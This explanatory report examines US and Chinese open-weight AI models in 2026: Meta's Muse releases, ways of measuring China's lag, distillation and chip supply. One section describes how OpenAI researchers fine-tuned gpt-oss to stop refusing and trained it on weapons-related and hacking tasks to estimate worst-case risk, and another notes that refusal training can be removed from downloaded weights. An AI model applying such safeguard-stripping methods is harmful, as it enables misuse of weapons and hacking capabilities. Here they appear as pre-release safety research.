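The competition scores may overstate the abilities of Claude and Gemini, since Meta noticed that both seemed to recall winning solutions in some cases. Even so, Muse Spark was clearly weaker at AI research and hacking, and about level with the best models on several biology and chemistry tests. Releasing its weights in April would probably have done little to speed up a Chinese laboratory's research. The risk of biological and chemical weapons gave Meta a better reason to hesitate, because it judged that the model, before safeguards, probably reached Meta's "high risk" category in that area.

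### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta updated Muse Spark in July (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*) and again on 5 August. It launched the August version, Muse Spark 1.2, as a closed model and did not mention open weights. Five days later it promised to publish them. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, an analysis from the consultancy Futurum, Patience (2026) argues that such a quick change of strategy looks like a response to something, and he points to the large share of downloads that Chinese open models had won while Llama stalled.

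| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open, with conditions |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open, almost no conditions |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with commercial limits |

Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day as the promise, along with an essay by Zuckerberg in favour of American open models. The model has 30 billion parameters and fits on a laptop or a PC with one consumer graphics card. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Its Apache 2.0 licence has none of the limits on large services and types of use that came with every Llama model, and it allows rivals to train their own models with Glimmer.

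Muse Spark Open is a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. It can take in about a million tokens at once, and Meta built it for programming and long autonomous tasks. Meta published the weights under its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use them for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Some businesses will therefore need Meta's agreement. The Llama license had similar limits, which did not stop Chinese military researchers from using Llama to build ChatBIT.

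The model is also easy to run for its size. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold all of it, so a small company or university department could start using it much sooner than it could start using Kimi K3. Being easy to run matters less to a large Chinese developer.

In October, Meta claimed first place for Muse Spark Open only among American open-weight models. Zuckerberg had written in August that American open models should be the best in the world, so the narrower claim suggests that Meta did not think it could say this one was. If a Chinese model that anyone could download was already as good overall, Muse Spark Open did not bring Chinese developers closer to the frontier, though it could still have helped them with particular skills.

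*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang expects developers in China to use the model and would welcome foreign adoption of its principles. He also expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of that work to be in the United States. This is the argument for being the world's supplier, and on that view Chinese use is a success rather than a drawback.

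He reasoned differently about Muse Wonder, the more advanced model Meta had just launched. He said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Meta calls Muse Wonder a frontier model but has given no performance data for it, so outsiders cannot tell how much better it is than the model Meta gave away.

### Safety tests for weights that anyone can change

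In April, Meta had reduced Muse Spark's risk from "high" to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting people who kept making them, and watching for suspicious behaviour over time. When people download a model's weights, only the refusal training comes with them, and a user can remove it by fine-tuning.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make it harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report soon afterwards. It said the results showed strong safeguards and that the model met its thresholds for release.

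Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, treats a move from closed to open release as a reason to update a model's risk report promptly. A prompt update could still come after the weights are published, when they can no longer be withdrawn. Strong safeguards also only partly determine the risk, because an attacker may be able to remove them. The risk then depends on how much help the model gives without them.

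On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller has 21 billion parameters and runs on a good laptop. OpenAI said the larger model performed close to the level of o4-mini, a closed reasoning model it had launched that April. Two days later, it released GPT-5, a stronger model, without its weights.

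Before the release, OpenAI's researchers did what they feared an attacker would do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*:

1. They trained the larger model to stop refusing, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests.
2. For biology, they trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web.
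3. For hacking, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's closed o3 and with open models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

The altered models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "high" level of danger in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss added at most a little to what people could do in biology. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the altered gpt-oss without any malicious training.

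This is a better test for open weights than measuring how often a model refuses. But a hostile state could spend more on fine-tuning than OpenAI did, and later methods or tools could get more out of the same weights. OpenAI compared gpt-oss after malicious training with other firms' open models that had not had such training. This was cautious in that, if anything, it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them.

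### No worse than what people can already download

OpenAI's researchers asked whether gpt-oss was dangerous by a fixed standard, and whether it was more dangerous than models anyone could already get. The second question suggests a rule that a firm may publish a model if it is no more dangerous than those already free to download. Meta has not stated this rule outright, but it comes close in saying that it wants to add no "new levels of safety risk". Under its framework, Meta also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar ones, including those from other developers.

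The reasoning is the same as for a rival's effective lag, and the Biden administration's short-lived export rule relied on it too.

If firms followed the rule strictly and had perfect tests, no release would raise the level of danger. In practice a firm has to allow some margin, because no two models score exactly the same. Suppose each firm will publish a model that scores up to 2 points above the highest-scoring model already available on some scale of dangerous ability. If the first firm uses its full margin, the baseline rises by 2 points, and the second firm measures its margin from there. After four such releases the baseline is 8 points higher, although each firm stayed within its margin.

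Errors in testing have a similar effect, because of the unilateralist's curse. If several firms each have a model slightly more dangerous than the baseline, the baseline rises if even one of them clears its model for release by mistake. That rise is permanent, whereas wrongly holding back a harmless model only delays its release.

Meta's figures for the original Muse Spark show a further problem. The company tested it on the difficult steps in making and using weapons, beside three open models that it did not name in its summary:

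| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

The closed Muse Spark was slightly safer than model A on biology, equal on operations and 13 points more capable on chemistry. A firm that averaged the three tests might call the two models roughly equal and publish Muse Spark. The best downloadable model scores would then be 66.7 on chemistry and still 56.3 on biology, and the next firm could justify releasing a model that reached both. These results are for the April model before safeguards, and Meta published a later version with more safety training, so they do not show that Muse Spark Open raised the baseline. They do show that the rule can give different results depending on whether a firm applies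 it to each test or to the overall result.

Supporters of open weights could fairly answer that the baseline rises mostly because developers who do not follow the rule, some of them Chinese, will publish better models anyway. On this view, an American firm that matches those models a month later changes little, and restraint by American firms would keep the baseline down only briefly. This argument is weaker when an American release is easier to use than the models it matches. Some of the open models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss were far too large for a single chip, so fewer people could run them even where their ability was equal.

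The rule is also a weak way to protect the American lead, because it covers weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI systems, while a country's lead depends on general ability. A firm could publish the world's best open model for programming or AI research and still satisfy the rule, as long as the model was no better than others at dangerous tasks. Meta built Muse Spark Open for programming. A release policy designed to protect a national lead would have to compare models' general abilities too, and no American firm has said it does this.

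### Who can afford to give a model away

The firms that publish the most generally lose the least by it. Patience points out that every developer has already paid for training by the time it decides whether to release a model, so the decision depends on what it would give up. Meta gave up very little by releasing Glimmer, because it had little chance of selling access to a 30-billion-parameter model when free ones from Google and Alibaba were about as good.

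Meta still loses useful information when it publishes a model. It gets no record of how people use the downloaded copies or where they fail, and it values that information enough to offer developers a large discount for it. Meta has also begun to sell access to the Muse models, which gives it more reason to keep the best ones closed. Its free cash flow fell by 91% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while it planned to spend at least $130 billion on equipment that year. Its release decisions fit this explanation. Meta put almost no conditions on the small model, put commercial limits on the large one, and did not publish the best one.

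Nvidia has the opposite interest, because every open model gives people a reason to buy chips. In December 2025 it announced its Nemotron 3 language models, in sizes of about 30 billion, 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. Newer versions followed in October 2026, along with models for robots, biology and quantum computing (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*). Nvidia presented these as models that European organisations could adapt with local data and run on their own machines, which would often contain Nvidia chips.

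Nemotron differs from Muse in that Nvidia publishes training data and recipes along with many of the weights. A Nemotron model could therefore help a Chinese developer's own research more than a stronger model released without data or recipes. But a well-equipped developer such as DeepSeek probably has good data already, and using the recipes still requires chips. Nobody has measured how much these releases help Chinese developers.

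Google gives away its smaller Gemma models and sells access to Gemini, the larger, closed family that competes at the frontier. When Meta released Glimmer, it compared the model with two others, one of which was the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. A free model of that size brings developers to Google's tools and runs on their own hardware, but it is too weak to replace Gemini for demanding work.

Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a service for fine-tuning open models, so it benefits from good ones. Its own Inkling models are open-weight. Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, beat other models under 100 billion parameters on tests of programming without human help while needing only about 20 gigabytes of memory, according to a summary from Futurum.

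The other American releases at the end of the year were also small or specialised, and none was likely to change how far China trails the frontier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists in its autumn news IBM's models for converting documents, which have 2 billion and 500 million parameters. On 1 December NVIDIA announced open models for robots, drug design and quick decisions by software agents, and said they would advance American technology leadership. Its next large language model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027.

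Commercial position explains these decisions better than a general belief in openness or a general fear of it. The same pattern appears in China, where Alibaba kept its most powerful new Qwen models closed in early 2026 after years of publishing its models. Meta may also have considered safety, but safety and commercial interest both favored the same decision on Muse Wonder, so that decision is poor evidence of either motive alone. A better test would be a model that was both profitable to publish and dangerous. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss comes nearest, but OpenAI found little danger and so did not have to choose between safety and profit.

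### How much of a lead a delay protects

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed product and published its weights 71 days later, the clearest case of an American firm opening its second-best model after a delay. OpenAI and Google instead built separate, weaker models to give away and never published the weights of the models they had sold. Nvidia has no closed frontier language model to protect.

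At the frontier's recent pace, a delay of 71 days, or about 2.3 months, equals a little under 3 points on Epoch AI's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model was 5 points behind the best closed one on the same index on 1 September 2026. The delay accounts for about half of that gap, and the rest has to come from the published model having been behind the frontier when it was new.

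How much the wait protects therefore depends mainly on the firm's own position. Suppose a foreign rival is five months behind the leader through its own work and can use downloaded weights at once:

| Firm's lag when it launches the closed model | Wait before publishing | Lag of the weights when published | Months the release takes off the rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 5 |
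| None | 2.3 months | 2.3 months | 2.7 |
| 2 months | 2.3 months | 4.3 months | 0.7 |
| 4 months | 2.3 months | 6.3 months | None |

If the American lead is five months, a firm four months behind the frontier does not shorten it by publishing after 71 days, and would shorten it by only one month by publishing at once. A firm at the frontier that also waited 71 days would cut the lead by more than half, and would have to wait the full five months to avoid shortening it. Meta's practice has been fairly safe for the American lead because Meta was behind. It would become much less safe if Muse Wonder or its successor reached the frontier and Meta opened it on the same schedule.

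The 71 days may also overstate the wait. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open shares its base model with a later version, Muse Spark 1.3. A base model is the result of the first and most expensive stage of training, before a developer teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Someone who downloads Muse Spark Open can therefore try to make up the difference with further training, and Meta supplied software for this on the day of release. A Chinese developer that is good at this later stage might have come closer to version 1.3 than the dates suggest.

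The wait does not stop distillation either, since rivals can pay for access from the first day. But it can improve safety even when it doesn't protect a lead. While a model is closed, its developer can see how people try to misuse it and fix the problems they find. Meta commits in its framework to including evidence from earlier deployments in its risk reports. Two months of public use should reveal some faults that testers missed, though attackers with the most to hide may prefer to wait until they can download the model.

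Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. That was close to Epoch AI's average of four months, and Hugging Face estimated two to five months in autumn 2026. With gaps that small, weights that an American firm released five or six months behind the frontier would usually arrive after equally good open models were already available. Whether the US lead survived then depended more on how quickly Chinese developers were improving their models than on how long the American firm waited.

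## How far behind China is in 2026, and what sets the distance

In 2026 most careful estimates put the best Chinese AI models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. The figure depends on the tests and the date, and it shifted in the summer, when the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released much stronger models. American open-weight models probably had little effect on the gap, because Chinese developers already had better models of their own. Chinese developers' own research, their distillation of closed American models and their access to chips matter more, though it is hard to say how much each contributes.

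### How the main testers measure the lag

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. At the frontier's recent pace, that range equals six to nine and a half months. The gap also works as an estimate for China, since the highest-scoring open-weight models in those months were all Chinese. Epoch AI's own estimate in months is lower because it counts near-ties as catching up.

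The American testing centre CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)). CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results, then looks for the date when American models had the same ability as the model it is evaluating. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI (2026) gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI used the same approach two months later in its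 *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Britain's AISI tested only hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also ran the models in simulated company networks. It regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

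| Tester and period | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
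| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. The evidence for a narrower gap in general ability is weaker. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other people's data to put open models 4 to 8 months behind, and the estimates for the first half of 2026 fall in the same range.

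### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look bad. V4 came within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in another programming language.

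GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 on that mathematics test (97.8% against 98.7%) but fell far behind it on PortBench (41.7% against 78.0%). Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

There are two likely reasons. Once models score above 95% on a test, it can no longer distinguish between them. Developers can also train towards public tests, which is harder with PortBench because CAISI keeps it private. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers train towards tests more than closed ones do, and warns that its figure may therefore be too low. The longer estimates are probably closer to the gap a user would notice on unfamiliar work.

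Some reports give the gap as a percentage difference in scores, which makes it look small. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model in May 2026 scored about 5% below the best American one, but American developers had needed more than six months to improve by that much.

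Public tests can also miss the best models, because developers do not always release them. Epoch AI cites safety, commercial and competitive reasons. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, on building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Comparing GLM-5.2 only with GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, would have put the American lead in this skill at 20 percentage points instead of 36.

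Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, so the gap between the labs' best models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones. This makes it hard for a firm to judge how long its lead would let it pause, because that requires comparing the best models inside the labs, and nobody outside can do that.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as a paid service and promised the weights by 27 July. It then published them with a technical report, according to the technology news site TechInformed. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and was by far the largest open-weight model at its launch. Companies can use it internally without special conditions, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

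*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 on its index, which placed it third. Fable 5 scored 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Opus 4.8 56, according to The Decoder. On this index, a Chinese model had therefore passed Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out a few weeks earlier, in June. K3 took first place on a test of automating office software.

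K3 did much worse at hacking. A week after the launch, government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries and did clearly better than GLM-5.2, which stopped at step 11.

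Axios reported that before K3, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the new model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Mozilla's estimate of about 4.4 months for open models in September is similar. K3 therefore ruled out the upper half of the old range, at least for now, but the US kept its lead.

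Z.ai narrowed the gap in hacking soon afterwards. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks by itself. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag in this skill was about four months.

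A lag also grows by a month every month until the follower releases something better, so an accurate estimate can go out of date. On 15 July the best Chinese open-weight model was probably GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier. Moonshot launched K3 the next day. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, this time because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

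### When American weights could have mattered

Epoch AI's index allows a comparison of American and Chinese open-weight models over time. For each date, the table gives the highest score among the models that were available by then and have published scores. All the closed models in it are American.

| End of | Best American open-weight model | Best Chinese model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
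| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.1 | About 125 to 129 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 |
| January 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.1 | DeepSeek R1, 139.9 | o1, 142.8 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, 140.8 | Qwen3-235B, 145.8 | GPT-5, 150.0 |
| May 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, 140.8 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 |

The Chinese figure for July 2024 is an inference. By May 2024, a Chinese model had come within a point of GPT-4, which scores 126.0. But Epoch AI found that the Chinese lag never fell below four months, so no Chinese model can have matched the month-old Claude 3.5 Sonnet by July. In the row for May 2026, Google's Gemma 4 is newer than gpt-oss and may be better, but it has no score.

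Under the effective-lag rule, American weights can determine the gap only when they are better than anything China already has. Of the four dates in the table, that was true only in July 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July, and on 19 September Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which scored slightly higher, at 129.4, and took about a fifth as much computing to train, according to Epoch AI. Llama 3.1 could therefore have narrowed the gap for at most 58 days, and a developer that needed two months to adapt it would have gained nothing.

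Llama 2 had been useful for a similarly short time in 2023, until 01.AI's Yi-34B passed it by about 4 points on this index. By January 2025 the best American open-weight model was almost 11 points behind R1, and the release of gpt-oss in August only halved that gap.

The estimates in the table have wide margins of error. R1's 90% interval, for example, runs from 137 to 145 and overlaps with o1's. But the whole interval for Llama 3.1 405B is below R1's, so the conclusion for January 2025 holds. The conclusion for August 2025 is less certain because the intervals for gpt-oss and Qwen3 overlap.

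In 2026, American firms came closest to changing the gap through an open release when Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, but Meta kept the model closed. Muse Spark scored 155.1, compared with 149.9 for Z.ai's GLM-5.1, the best Chinese model that day. Publishing the weights would have given Chinese developers a model 5 points better than their own, a difference of more than four months at the frontier's pace. K2.6 reduced that advantage twelve days later, and K3 probably ended it in July. The margins of error overlap here too, and Muse Spark was weak at AI research, which would have limited its effect on the next Chinese model. Still, keeping it closed probably protected some of the American lead for about three months.

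Epoch AI's comparison ends before the release of K3 and before Meta published Muse Spark Open in October. If the later versions of Muse Spark were no worse than the first, Meta's open model would score at least 155 on Epoch AI's index, which would make it the strongest American challenge to Chinese open models since 2024. But K3 had already matched GPT-5.5 on another index, and GPT-5.5 scores 158 on Epoch AI's, so Muse Spark Open probably came too late to give Chinese developers a model with more general ability than they already had. Nobody has published scores that would confirm or refute this.

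### Chinese research

If American weights did not set the distance, other factors moved Chinese developers forward and kept them from catching up. The dates of Chinese advances provide a little evidence about those factors. Chinese progress was fastest when American firms were releasing little of use. Between January and July 2025, the best Chinese score on the index rose by 6 points, while the strongest American open-weight release in that period, Llama 4 Maverick, scored only 133, well below R1. OpenAI then published gpt-oss in August, and the best Chinese score rose by less than a point in the rest of the year. It rose another 5 points between January and April 2026, when no American firm published anything that scored near the Chinese models.

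That pattern cannot prove much because there are so few releases and the margins are so wide, but it counts against the idea that Chinese developers were waiting for American weights to build on.

Chinese models have also done well with little computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10^24 operations. Its estimate for GPT-5 is eleven times as high, though it calls that figure speculative. K2.5 came out about five and a half months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it. An elevenfold reduction in computing suggests strong research, even though later developers benefit from improved methods.

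Chinese progress also comes from several companies. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese firms were working at the frontier of open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have each had a claim to the best Chinese model at some point since the start of 2025. They publish weights and papers, so they can learn from one another even without American releases.

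But developers can also save computing through distillation, which means training on a better model's worked answers. The quality of Chinese models that cost little to train might therefore come from research, distillation, or both.

### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese labs had collected about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models to reason like R1, so 16 million would be a lot of material for this kind of training, even if several labs shared it and discarded most of it.

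Sixteen million exchanges would be very little data for pre-training, the stage that produces a base model. At 2,000 tokens each, they would come to about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used for V3. Distillation should therefore help most with the later stage of training. This fits thezvi's judgement that K3 was "somewhat distilled" and closer to the frontier in later training than in pre-training.

In November, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report with the House's committee on China, finding that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. The committees wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. This establishes that distillation happened on a large scale, but to show how much progress depends on it, the committees would also need to estimate what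 those developers would have achieved without it. They also found that American companies were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, which involves neither distillation nor open weights.

A model's hacking ability may help show whether its skills came from distillation or from its developer's own research. The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation might explain K3's poor results at hacking. That would make sense if closed American models refuse most requests for help with attacks, leaving a rival few good answers to copy. A distilled model would then do well at office work and badly at building exploits, as K3 did.

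GLM-5.3 is harder to explain this way. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Z.ai should have had little chance to copy its answers, yet Z.ai produced a model with similar abilities in about four months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also good at hacking and was generally available, but it had safeguards. Z.ai could in principle have used stolen outputs or weights, but it more likely trained its model directly on hacking tasks. Software can easily check whether a model has broken into a practice system, so hacking suits the trial-and-error training that DeepSeek described in its R1 paper.

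The best test of how much distillation matters would be a sudden loss of access to American models. If American firms closed most of the fraudulent accounts at once, and Chinese models then fell further behind in office work and conversation but not in areas with checkable answers, distillation would look important. Ahmed's warning about a nine-month gap is partly a prediction of this kind. But export controls are tightening over the same period, so a wider gap would not by itself show which measure had worked.

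### Chips and smuggling

Chip supply explains why China is still behind better than it explains why the gap is so small. The final training run for a good model does not need an enormous number of chips. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that V4 Pro took roughly three times as much computing. At V3's efficiency, 10,000 of the same chips could train V4 Pro in about five weeks. A large Chinese company could legally own that many.

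But a developer also needs chips for experiments, failed attempts, generating training data and serving customers, and the United States has nearly five times China's computing power. A chip shortage should be most visible in pre-training, where there are fewer ways to save computing power, and which is where thezvi thought K3 was furthest behind. K3's size suggests that Moonshot had found a way to train a much bigger model, though parameter counts alone do not show how much computing the training used.

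Smuggled chips add to China's supply but do not appear in official sales. Smuggling is hard to measure from the models, because smuggled and legal chips produce the same results. Without records of the chips in Chinese data centres, or in foreign ones that Chinese firms rent, nobody can say how much a model like K3 depended on chips that export controls were meant to keep out of China.

These causes also reinforce one another, so it may not be possible to measure each one's contribution exactly. More chips let a company run more experiments and get more out of distilled data, while better research makes a limited supply of chips go further. The effect of American open weights is easier to assess than that of the other causes because the models' scores and release dates are public. Based on both, they seem to have contributed only a little to the level of the best Chinese models since September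 2024. They may still have saved smaller Chinese firms some work, or served as a base for experiments, as Llama did for DeepSeek's distilled models.

### American firms that build on Chinese weights

By 2026 strong open-weight models mostly flowed from China to the United States. House Homeland Security Committee staff and their colleagues began investigating this in April and obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that American businesses, from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, were increasingly adopting Chinese models because these were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as leading American ones. They also concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. Muse Spark Open came out only five weeks before their report, which may have been too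 late to change that finding.

No reliable count of this use exists, because a company can download a model once, retrain it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from. Stanford HAI and others use download figures to show that Chinese models have pulled ahead, but these figures count copies rather than customers. In September 2025, CAISI noted that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models, but it also found that DeepSeek trailed American developers in adoption.

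Price explains much of the appeal of Chinese models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28. In a similar comparison, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Customers who would be happy with a less capable American model save much less. CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. K3 was priced closer to American models, at 40% less than Opus 4.8, according to Axios.

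Chinese open-weight models do little for the American lead at the frontier, since the leading American firms already have better models. But they help other American companies, which can use a capable model without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. If a lead means being ahead in using AI, Chinese releases may have strengthened the American position, much as Llama once helped developers abroad.

The committees worry more about dependence. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap, and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. A model on a company's own machines differs in an important way, because its maker cannot switch it off or stop the company from using the version it has. The company depends on China only for the next version, but that could still be a serious problem if it has built its products around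 one family of models and the developer stops publishing or changes the licence.

### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese labs seemed to be closing their best models. Alibaba had already closed its largest Qwen models, but these were not the best in China. On 20 April Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, and the same day Moonshot published the weights of K2.6, which scored 151.6. Moonshot and Z.ai then published the weights of their strongest models in the summer, with delays of about two weeks or less. As of the autumn, China's best models still had open weights.

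That could change quickly. House Homeland Security Committee chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Licences are also becoming stricter for large commercial users. Chinese developers have been making heavy losses, which gives them a reason to charge for models they now give away.

If the best Chinese developers closed their models, China's lag would not change at first, because keeping a model private doesn't make it worse. But other developers would lose access to the weights. Suppose the best Chinese lab is five months behind the American frontier and keeps its weights private, while a second Chinese lab is nine months behind. If an American firm then publishes a model six months behind the frontier, and the second lab can use it at once, that lab's lag falls from nine months to six, while China's stays at five.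 As long as the first lab publishes its weights, the second can already get to five months by using them, so the American release would not reduce its lag any further.

American open weights would then matter more than they have since 2024. They could bring more Chinese companies close to the frontier, and the best of them might eventually overtake the one that had closed its models. With no comparable Chinese model free to download, an American firm that withheld its weights could also keep that level of ability from criminals, small states and less advanced developers for longer.

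If Chinese firms stopped releasing new weights, American firms would face more pressure to publish their own. Companies that now use Qwen, Kimi or GLM would want a replacement, and the first American firm to offer one could win most of them. The House committees already want an American alternative to Chinese open models. A good replacement would have to be about as capable as the best Chinese weights, and without new Chinese releases, it would soon be the best model anyone could download, including in China.

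The lag would become harder to measure if Chinese developers sold access only at home or kept their best models for internal use. American officials would have to rely on intelligence, leaks and the developers' own results, and firms hoping to use a lead to work on safety would know less about how large it was. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, where Z.ai could not see the questions or alter the model. When it tested K3 before the weights were out, it could run only a smaller selection of hacking tests.

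## Open weights in the 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. In July officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for the means to slow AI development. Open weights matter to both disputes because a government can't force the withdrawal of a model once its weights are published, as it can with a closed model, and because companies that agree to slow down may lose more by doing so if another American firm keeps publishing weights.

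### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. It sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern.

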